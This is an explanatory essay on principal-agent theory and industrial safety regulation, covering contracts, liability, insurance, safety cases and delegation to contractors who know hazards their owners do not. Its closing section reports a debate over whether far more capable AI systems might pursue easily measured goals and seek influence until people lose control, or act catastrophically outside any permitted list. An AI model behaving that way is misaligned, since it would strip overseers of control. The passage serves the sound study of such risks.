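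The contractor's past successes do not justify such a strong belief. If a method has produced ten good designs in ten attempts, and the owner had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the eleventh will be bad is 1/12, which is far larger than the risks in question. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically. Three years later, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before software goes into operation.

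Some later work supports stronger reliability claims by changing the design. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), pair a complex main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1-in-100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a perfect backup works on every input, including the hard ones. Testing alone would need 3 million demands to support the same claim. Similarly, Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if a design has few interacting parts.

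But somebody has to supply the 1 in 100 from proofs, analysis and experience, which an expert can judge and the owner usually can't. The same is true of the 999,000 hours. When failures are rare, confidence in a system depends mostly on trust in the people who vouch for it, who are often the people who built it.

Certifiers have responded by examining how developers work. Littlewood and Strigini quote a civil aviation standard that gave guidance on good practice and documentation rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a product met such a limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

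### Which signals to pay for

Outcomes that say so little about care are also a poor basis for pay. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should depend on results when an agent dislikes risk and the principal cannot see his effort. If the agent can only be careful or careless, and the principal is indifferent to risk, the best contract that makes him careful satisfies

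1/U′(s) = λ + μ(1 − f₀/f₁).

Here s is his pay after a given outcome, U′(s) is the value to him of a little more money, and λ and μ are positive constants. The outcome has probability f₁ if he is careful and f₀ if he is careless. The more an outcome points to carelessness, the lower his pay should be.

With the contractor's figures, the bracket is 1 − 0.001/0.0001 = −9 after a rupture and 1 − 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.0009, after a year without one. If U is logarithmic, 1/U′(s) equals s, so the contractor should get a very small bonus for a clean year and a penalty about 10,000 times as large for a rupture.

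The owner can do better by also using other signals. Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, even an imperfect signal is worth using if it adds to what the outcome reveals. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result about hidden action.

Suppose a careful contractor has complete temperature records for 90 per cent of its welds and a careless one for 50 per cent. The owner picks one weld at random and finds the record complete. If she initially thought both kinds of contractor equally likely, she should now be 64 per cent sure that hers is careful. She has learned more from that one record than from ten vessels running safely for ten years. But once pay depends on the records, a careless contractor may keep perfect records and neglect the aspects of quality that nobody can write into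 the contract.

The signal must also track the danger it is used to judge. In March 2005, a tower overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls are common enough to count, but counting them does little to predict whether a tower will overflow.

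Information can lose its value when the agent has limited liability. Pierre Chaigneau, Alex Edmans and Daniel Gottlieb showed in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (2014) that if a bad outcome already reduces the agent's pay to zero, an additional bad signal makes no difference because his pay can't fall further.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

The large penalty in Holmstrom's formula assumes that the agent can pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what happens when a party could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a rupture at a large chemical plant would do 10 billion of harm, and the firm that runs the plant is worth 500 million. Care reduces the annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It therefore prevents expected harm of

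0.0009 × 10 billion = 9 million a year.

The firm can lose only what it has, so care saves it

0.0009 × 500 million = 450,000 a year.

If care costs 3 million a year, society would gain 6 million from it, but the firm will not take it. Raising the damages to 100 billion does not change this decision, since the firm already loses everything it has. The penalty F in the deterrence condition for audits is likewise limited to the firm's total assets.

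The firm may also run plants that cost society more than they earn. Without care, this plant causes expected harm of 10 million a year. With care, the precautions and the remaining harm together cost 4 million a year. If the plant earns 2 million a year, it is not worth running either way. But a firm that takes no care expects to pay only 500,000 a year in damages, so it keeps the plant open.

These calculations assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. Shavell found that this strengthens the incentive, because a careful firm then escapes liability. Here the effect is small, since care saves the firm 500,000 instead of 450,000. If care only halved the risk, it would save the firm 500,000 under negligence and 250,000 under strict liability. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it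 can tell what due care was, which is hard in a technical dispute.

Firms can also reduce what they have to lose. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the ceiling on liability for spills, shippers and cargo owners began reorganizing to limit their exposure. Lawmakers can respond by making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries or by threatening managers with prison. Shavell notes that shared liability works to the extent that the party sharing it has assets of its own and some control over the risk, and that criminal punishment is costly.

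### Insurance, minimum assets and bonds

A firm worth 500 million has little reason to insure against a loss of 10 billion. If it bought full cover, 95 per cent of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell proved that a firm in this position buys no cover if it is indifferent to risk.

A government can make insurance compulsory. For the chemical plant, a fair premium for full cover is 10 million a year if the firm is careless and 1 million if it is careful. If the insurer can tell whether the firm is careful, it will charge accordingly, and care will save the firm 9 million a year, the same amount it saves society. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm takes no care. Compulsory insurance could then make the plant more dangerous than it was when the firm stood to lose its 500 million.

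The insurer therefore has to know something about safety. It can easily confirm that a relief valve is in place, but it is harder to judge, in Shavell's example, how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. An insurer that has never heard of hydrogen attack will give a plant with the wrong steel the same discount as a plant with the right steel. An insurer that can't see precautions can leave part of the loss with the firm, and Holmstrom showed that the best accident insurance then includes a deductible. But the deductible can't be larger than the firm's wealth.

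Instead of requiring liability insurance, the government could let only firms with enough assets take part. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two policies. If insurers can observe how much care firms take, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. If they can't, either may be better.

In one of his examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100 whatever anyone does. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and should stay out, while the rest would gain 15. An asset requirement of 50 keeps out everyone who would gain 5, but it also excludes anyone who would gain 15 and has less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs 10, so it also deters those who would gain 5, but it excludes only those who can't pay the 10.

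In another example, spending 2.49 on care reduces the chance of the same harm from 15 to 10 per cent. Someone with assets of 50 saves an expected 0.05 × 50 = 2.50 by being careful, which is slightly more than the care costs. If the law makes him buy insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on how careful he is, paying it leaves him with less than 50 to lose, and he stops taking care.

A bond works like an asset requirement, except that someone else holds the money and keeps it if there is an accident. This helps when an owner fears that her contractor will have dissolved or paid out its profits by the time a hidden fault causes a rupture. But a bond doesn't give a firm more money to lose. To make care worth 3 million a year to the chemical firm, the bond would have to be about 3.3 billion. A bank might post it on the firm's behalf, but the bank would then bear most of the loss and, like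 an insurer, would need to know whether the firm was careful.

### Rewarding time without accidents

If an agent has little wealth, the principal can still give him something to lose by deferring his pay. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, worked out the best contract of this kind for an operation with rare, large losses. The operation expands only after a long enough period without losses, and if the loss-free period continues, the agent gets paid. A loss suspends his pay. Further losses also stop investment, and if they accumulate, the principal shrinks the operation.

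Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, show why shrinking is necessary. Suppose carelessness saves the agent B a year on each unit of the operation and raises the yearly accident rate by Δλ. To make care worthwhile, an accident must reduce the agent's expected future pay by at least

b = B/Δλ

per unit. Afterwards he must still have at least b per unit left, or he will have too little to lose in the next accident. If his expected pay per unit, w, was below 2b before the accident, there isn't enough left for the whole operation, and the principal has to cut it to a fraction (w − b)/b of its former size.

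Suppose a contractor runs ten vessels for the owner. Carelessness would save it 20,000 a year on each vessel and raise the accident rate by 2 percentage points, so b is 1 million. The contractor expects 15 million in future pay. An accident costs it 10 million of this. The remaining 5 million can keep it careful on only five vessels, so the owner takes away the other five.

The contract keeps the agent careful at all times, so every accident in the model is bad luck. The principal still shrinks a profitable business run by a diligent agent, because otherwise she could no longer keep him careful. Biais and colleagues find that if the business can grow only slowly, it eventually shrinks to nothing.

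The scheme also gets expensive as accidents get rarer. If carelessness raises the accident rate by only 0.0009, as at the chemical plant, b rises from 1 million to about 22 million per vessel. The owner would have to keep at least 220 million of future pay at stake to stop the contractor from saving 200,000 a year on its ten vessels.

An insurer could run a similar scheme. In one version, the firm pays the deductible from its cash reserve and has to shrink if the reserve is too small. Its premium falls as long as there is no accident and rises sharply after one.

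All this works best when accidents follow soon after carelessness. In the model, the accident rate depends only on how careful the agent is at that moment. But a contractor that chose the wrong steel for hydrogen service could collect ten years of rewards for accident-free operation while fissures grew in the metal. The owner would have to hold back pay for as long as such damage takes to appear, and a contractor that needs cash sooner will charge her for waiting.

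### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares requiring firms to take precautions with making them pay for harm afterwards. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks and precautions than the regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, since courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm appears late or is hard to trace.

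These considerations conflict when failures are rare and hidden. The contractor knows far more about the steel than any regulator, which favours liability. But it could not pay for a catastrophe, and nobody may be able to prove why the vessel ruptured, both of which favour regulation. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together. In his 1986 paper he added that regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules. A firm that only has to obey rules also doesn't pay for the harm it causes while obeying them, so too many firms may still take up a dangerous activity.

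How much a regulator needs to know depends on which stage of a firm's work she regulates. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), divide this work into planning, acting and producing results, any of which she can regulate.

| What the regulator requires | Example for the vessels | What she must know beforehand | What she must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular means | A grade of steel and a scan every two years | Which precautions work at each plant | Whether the firm took them |
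| A result | Less than one rupture per 10,000 vessel-years | How much risk to allow | The risk itself, which would take about 30,000 vessel-years |
| A management plan | A list of hazards, with controls for each | What a competent plan contains | The plan, and whether the firm follows it |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that telling firms which methods to use suits industries in which firms are alike, because one rule then fits them all. Requiring particular results suits cases in which the regulator can measure those results cheaply. If firms differ and results are hard to measure, the regulator may do best to require each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan. Their examples include food processing and American chemical plants that handle dangerous substances.

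Requiring a plan uses the firm's knowledge but does not give the firm a reason to share the regulator's goals, so it may write an excellent plan and never carry it out. There is some evidence that planning rules can still work. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that American manufacturing plants subject to rules on pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. But plants can measure their releases every year, so their managers could see whether a plan was working, while managers get much less feedback on a plan to prevent a rupture.

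### The offshore safety case

Britain adopted a stricter arrangement for its offshore oil and gas industry after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused an explosion and fires that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that its work permit system was effective. He also found the government's inspections so superficial that they did little to test how the company managed safety.

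Cullen recommended requiring each operator to make a case for the safety of its own installation. Under regulations that took effect in 1993, the operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and assess the risks. It must also show that it has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An installation can't lawfully operate unless the regulator accepts its case. The operator must then follow the case and review it regularly. Later rules added independent verification of the equipment on which safety depends.

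The safety case requires the operator, who knows more than the regulator, to argue that its platform is safe. The regulator must be able to follow the operator's reasoning, test its assumptions and recognise weak evidence, but she does not need to know the right design for every platform. Many of the probabilities in a safety case describe events too rare to measure, so they depend on models of how equipment fails. She has to judge whether those models are complete, which takes more skill than checking that a platform has the prescribed parts.

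The regulator must also be willing to refuse. In the delegation models, a veto works well when the fallback makes the agent propose what the principal wants. Here the fallback is no production at all, which should give an operator a strong reason to do so. But a shutdown hurts the country as well as the firm, and an operator that expects the regulator to back down can submit a weaker case.

Britain's offshore industry has had no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since. By the 3/p rule, 33 years without one under the new regulations support only the claim that the annual risk is below about 9 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the system works. Regulators can learn more from gas leaks, which are frequent enough to count and can start the same chain of events. Fewer leaks would be a good sign, but would reveal little about dangers that are not preceded by leaks.

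A bad safety case can make people complacent. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably after leaking fuel reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. The people involved had treated the exercise as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for some 30 years must be safe.

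## Failures that the principal cannot describe in advance

Safety cases and contracts cover only the hazards that their writers thought of. Suppose one plant owner has heard of hydrogen attack and puts the chance of it in her vessels at 1 in 100,000. She can ask which steel the contractor plans to use, attach a penalty to the wrong choice and raise her estimate if another plant has trouble. Another owner has never heard of hydrogen attack, so she doesn't know to ask about it. She has given it no probability, not even zero, because she has never considered the question.

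Standard models can describe an owner who thinks hydrogen attack is unlikely, but not one who is unaware of it, because they assume that both parties know every possible state and action. Even Maskin and Tirole's answer to indescribable events requires the parties to know what those events could be worth to them.

Awareness also changes differently from belief. Evidence shifts probability among possibilities the principal already has in mind, whereas a new idea adds a possibility. She can't become unaware of it again, so a contractor has to think carefully about what it mentions and when.

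### A safeguard that only the contractor knows about

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, model delegation when the agent knows every available option and the principal knows only some of them. Before learning the state, the agent can tell the principal about options she doesn't know. She then lists the options she permits, which can include only those she is aware of. The agent then learns the state and chooses from her list.

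In the margin example with a bias of 0.1, suppose the owner knows of a light vessel with a margin of 0.02 and of heavier vessels with any margin from 0.2 upwards. The contractor also knows of a safeguard, a reinforcing sleeve that raises the light vessel's margin to 0.1. If the contractor tells the owner about the sleeve, she will forbid the plain light vessel and permit the sleeved one and the heavier ones. The contractor will then fit a sleeve whenever s is below 0.25, and the owner's average loss will be 0.0088.

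If the contractor keeps quiet, she must decide whether to permit the plain light vessel. The contractor would build it whenever s was below 0.21. Those vessels need a margin of 0.105 on average, which is slightly closer to 0.02 than to 0.2, so she permits it. Her average loss is now 0.0096, and the contractor's falls from 0.0028 to 0.0011. A vessel that needs a margin of 0.2 ends up with 0.02.

The contractor gains by hiding the moderate option, because the extreme one then looks like a reasonable compromise. Auster and Pavoni show that this holds generally. When the best delegation set is a single range, the agent reveals everything if the principal already knows of the option at the edge of that range, and otherwise hides that option and others on either side of it. In the version where every margin is available, a contractor with a bias of 0.1 would hide all the designs with margins between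 0.017 and 0.183. The owner's loss would be 0.0095, compared with 0.0087 under the best floor and 0.0100 with no floor, so the contractor's silence removes about two-thirds of the floor's benefit. An owner who can afford a little independent advice should therefore ask what designs exist close to the minimum she has in mind.

Some evidence of this behaviour comes from finance. In an earlier study, Auster and Pavoni asked roughly 1,400 Italian retail investors what their advisers had offered them. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products, and saw those products as more extreme. This matches the model's prediction, although the data are self-reported and advisers may have had other reasons to show these investors less.

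The result depends on the owner not knowing that a sleeve is possible. If she could describe one but was unsure whether anyone made it, she could permit it in case it existed. She could also permit "any design with a margin of at least 0.1", but that would approve designs she had never seen, including a sleeve that might trap water against the steel. A contract that lists only what is forbidden is riskier still, because the contractor may use anything she failed to think of and has no reason to tell her about it. A list of permitted designs excludes the dangers she failed to think of, along with safeguards such as the sleeve.

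### Proposing the safeguard later

The owner can recover some of those safeguards by agreeing to consider new designs after the contractor has learned s. In the example, the contractor would propose the sleeve whenever s was between 0.16 and 0.25, because for those vessels it prefers a margin of 0.1 to either 0.02 or 0.2. The owner can work out this range once she hears of the sleeve. She accepts because, if she refused, more than half of these vessels would get a margin of 0.02. Her average loss falls from 0.0096 to 0.0093, and the contractor gains too.

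Auster and Pavoni find that the owner will accept many such proposals, including some that she ought to refuse. Suppose the contractor knows of a series of designs with margins between 0.02 and 0.2, and has a vessel that needs 0.29. It wants a margin of 0.19 and proposes a design that has it. An owner who knew of the whole series would infer that s was 0.29 and refuse, and would get a margin of 0.2. But this owner has heard only of the proposed design. She infers that s is between 0.205 and 0.295, sees a risk that refusing will get her the light vessel, and accepts.

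For any given starting list, the principal gains on average from considering new proposals. But a contractor that can propose designs later has less reason to mention them at the start. In the version where every margin is available, considering new proposals helps her only if she already knows of a design within about 0.12 of the best floor. If the nearest design she knows of is 0.15 away, the contractor hides more designs than it would if she didn't consider new proposals, and her loss rises from 0.0095 to 0.0098.

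### Not knowing how often danger arises

An owner may know what could happen but not how often. With a new kind of plant, for example, she may be sure that the right margin is between 0 and 1 but have no basis for saying that 0.9 is rarer than 0.3. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal in this position. Her regret in each state is how much worse she does than if she had known the state, and she chooses the rule that makes her largest regret as small as possible. Their agent wants decisions that are too high, so the results apply to the margin example with high and low reversed.

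If the principal has to choose one fixed list of permitted margins, her largest loss is at least b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Any list that lets the contractor respond to s exposes her to the contractor's full bias in some state. If she ignores the contractor, her best margin is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at either end of the scale. So for any bias below 0.5, she should let the contractor choose. A floor equal to b does not change her largest loss, so she can keep it.

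The principal can do better by drawing the list at random. When the bias is 0.5, every fixed list leaves her with a possible loss of at least 0.25. Suppose that with probability 1/3 she permits only a margin of 0.75, and otherwise she permits any margin from 0 to 0.5.

| Right margin, s | Loss if only 0.75 is allowed | Loss if 0 to 0.5 is allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |
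| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Each list does badly where the other does well, so the average is never above 0.1875.

The best rule always permits one default margin and always forbids a band of margins just below it. Sometimes it also permits a range below that band, with limits drawn at random. With

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)),

the default is 1 − a₀, the forbidden band stretches down from there to 1 − 2b + a₀, and the largest average loss is a₀². For a bias of 0.5, the default is 0.59 and the band ends at 0.41. A contractor whose vessel needs a margin of 1 wants 0.5, which is equally far from both, so it stays with the default. If she allowed 0.55, it would take that instead. With a less demanding vessel it will choose a margin below the band whenever the draw permits one that suits it. Her largest average loss is 0.166.

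The improvement over a fixed list shrinks quickly as the bias falls. For a bias of 0.3, the best random rule reduces her largest loss from 0.090 to 0.081, and for a bias of 0.1 it makes almost no difference. A random rule would also be hard to defend after an accident, because two identical vessels could get walls of different strength, and a good average would not protect the people beside the weaker one.

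An owner who doesn't know how often dangerous states arise need not take the decision back for that reason alone, because she will never lose more than b², however often they occur. He and colleagues also show that she does not need to know the exact bias, since a rule designed for the largest bias she thinks possible is still the best one.

This changes if weak vessels are much worse than overbuilt ones. If weakness is k times as bad, the same reasoning about fixed lists implies that she should delegate only if b is below 1/(1 + √k). The limit is 0.25 for k = 9 and 0.1 for k = 81. If an owner faces a possible catastrophe and has no idea of the frequencies, she should therefore set a single high margin herself unless the contractor's interests are very close to hers.

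The owner also has to know the largest margin a vessel could need. Suppose one vessel needs a margin of 1.5 because of a hazard she has never heard of. If she has fixed the margin at 0.5, it is too small by 1. If she has let a contractor that knows about the hazard choose the margin, with no upper limit, the error is only b. An owner who suspects that her list of hazards is incomplete should be slow to cap how much protection an expert may add.

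### Paying for bad news

The contractor may learn of a danger and keep quiet because the news reflects badly on its work. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) work out what it costs to hear such news early. Their model also gives a reason to let the agent cancel a project.

Suppose the contractor overhauls a vessel and then estimates the chance that it will run for a year without failing. The owner gains 1 million if it does, loses 1 million if it fails, and gets nothing if she cancels the restart. Careful work costs the contractor an extra 24,000, and the owner can reward the contractor but not fine it.

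| Chance that the vessel will run | How often, after careful work | How often, after careless work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |

If she never cancels, 72 per cent of vessels run after careful work and 48 per cent after careless work. A bonus of 100,000 for each vessel that runs is then just enough to make the contractor careful. The bonus costs her 72,000 per vessel on average and leaves her with 368,000.

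Suppose she wants to cancel the restart of the worst vessels. A contractor that sees a 10 per cent chance of success expects to earn 10,000 by saying nothing, so she must pay it 10,000 for the warning. This does not raise her average bill, because the contractor would have earned the same amount on average by staying silent. She avoids the likely failures and ends up with 448,000.

If she also wants to hear about the vessels with a 40 per cent chance, she has to pay 40,000 for a warning. She can't pay less for warnings about the worst vessels, because the contractor would then describe every bad vessel as a 40 per cent one, and nobody will learn how a cancelled vessel would have performed. Careless work produces the worst vessels four times as often, and each of them now earns the contractor 40,000. Careful work brings in only 15,000 more than careless work, which doesn't cover the cost of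 taking care, so the contractor stops being careful. To prevent that, the owner must raise the bonus to 160,000 and the payment for a warning to 64,000. Her average bill rises from 72,000 to 120,000, and she is left with 440,000.

The principal therefore does slightly better by restarting vessels that will probably fail. Levitt and Snyder prove that a principal who wants high effort should commit to continuing some projects on which she expects to lose money. Few people would accept this for a pressure vessel, and in the model it is no longer her best choice once failures are costly enough. If a failure costs 2 million, she earns 370,000 by paying for both kinds of warning and 258,000 by paying only for the worst kind. Where failures do great harm, she should pay for mild warnings too, and pay more for success so that the contractor remains careful.

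When the principal wants to restart some doubtful vessels, she has to keep her word after hearing the bad news, so it can help to let the contractor decide. With a bonus of 100,000 and a payment of 10,000 for cancelling, the contractor will cancel the restart of only the worst vessels. If she can't credibly give up the decision, she may do best not to ask for warnings.

A warning costs the principal nothing if her response to it doesn't affect whether the vessel fails. For example, she might order a spare vessel or buy insurance and still pay the contractor by results. Warnings also cost less from people who did not do the work, such as independent auditors, because bad news does not count against them.

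An owner who doesn't pay her contractor for reporting bad news should be suspicious when the contractor is silent. The laboratory study *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* found that people with favourable information disclosed it, while people with less favourable information tended to withhold it. The people receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. They at least knew what the other person might be withholding, whereas an owner who has never heard of hydrogen attack won't notice that her contractor hasn't mentioned it.

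### When the expert does not know either

Delegation and payments for warnings both rely on what the contractor knows, which may be far more than the owner knows and still not enough. Suppose hydrogen adds 0.3 to the margin every vessel needs, and neither party has heard of the problem. With a bias of 0.1, the contractor builds 0.4 too little, so the owner loses 0.16. If she had set every margin at 0.5 herself, she would have lost 0.173 on average. Without the hydrogen, she would have lost 0.01 by delegating and an average of 0.083 by setting the margins herself.

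The contractor still understands each vessel much better than she does, but nearly all the benefit of delegating is gone. If the hidden need is above about 0.37, she does better with her own crude figure. The contractor's bias and the missing hazard both make the vessel too weak, and because the loss grows with the square of the total error, together they cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses each would cause alone.

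In April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that hydrogen attack had weakened the exchanger's carbon steel under conditions that the industry's standard charts treated as safe. Engineers had based the charts on past experience, so the charts could not show a danger that nobody had yet reported. The Board also found that the specialists who reviewed the exchanger had relied on its design conditions instead of measuring the actual ones, so lack of effort played a part. But even an honest contractor who followed the charts would have told the owner that the steel was suitable.

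Better incentives would help only if they led somebody to question the charts. Without naming the hazard, an owner can limit the harm from any rupture, for example by keeping people away from the vessel during a restart.

### The dispute over far more capable agents

Some writers have asked whether agency theory still applies when the agent is much more capable than the principal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that AI systems might pursue easily measured goals and seek influence until people lost control of them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency research has not found that smarter agents cause more problems, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses. He compared this to a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse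 off with abler ones.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argued that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. This assumption excludes the danger that an AI system will do something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. After talking to several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also expected little from adding unawareness to the models, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the modeller's assumptions.

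Hanson objected that unawareness is common in ordinary agency relationships, and that a simple model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly, as with supply and demand. He thought anyone who considers AI a special case should have to show why. More recently, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) called agency theory and the law of agency robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

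Auster and Pavoni's work supports Hanson on one point, since few people would have guessed from the model's assumptions that an agent reveals extreme options and hides moderate ones. But the agent in their model can choose only from the principal's list, so she is safe from options she has never heard of. As Carlier and Davidson point out, research on delegation assumes that such limits hold, so it can't show whether a far more capable agent would stay within them.
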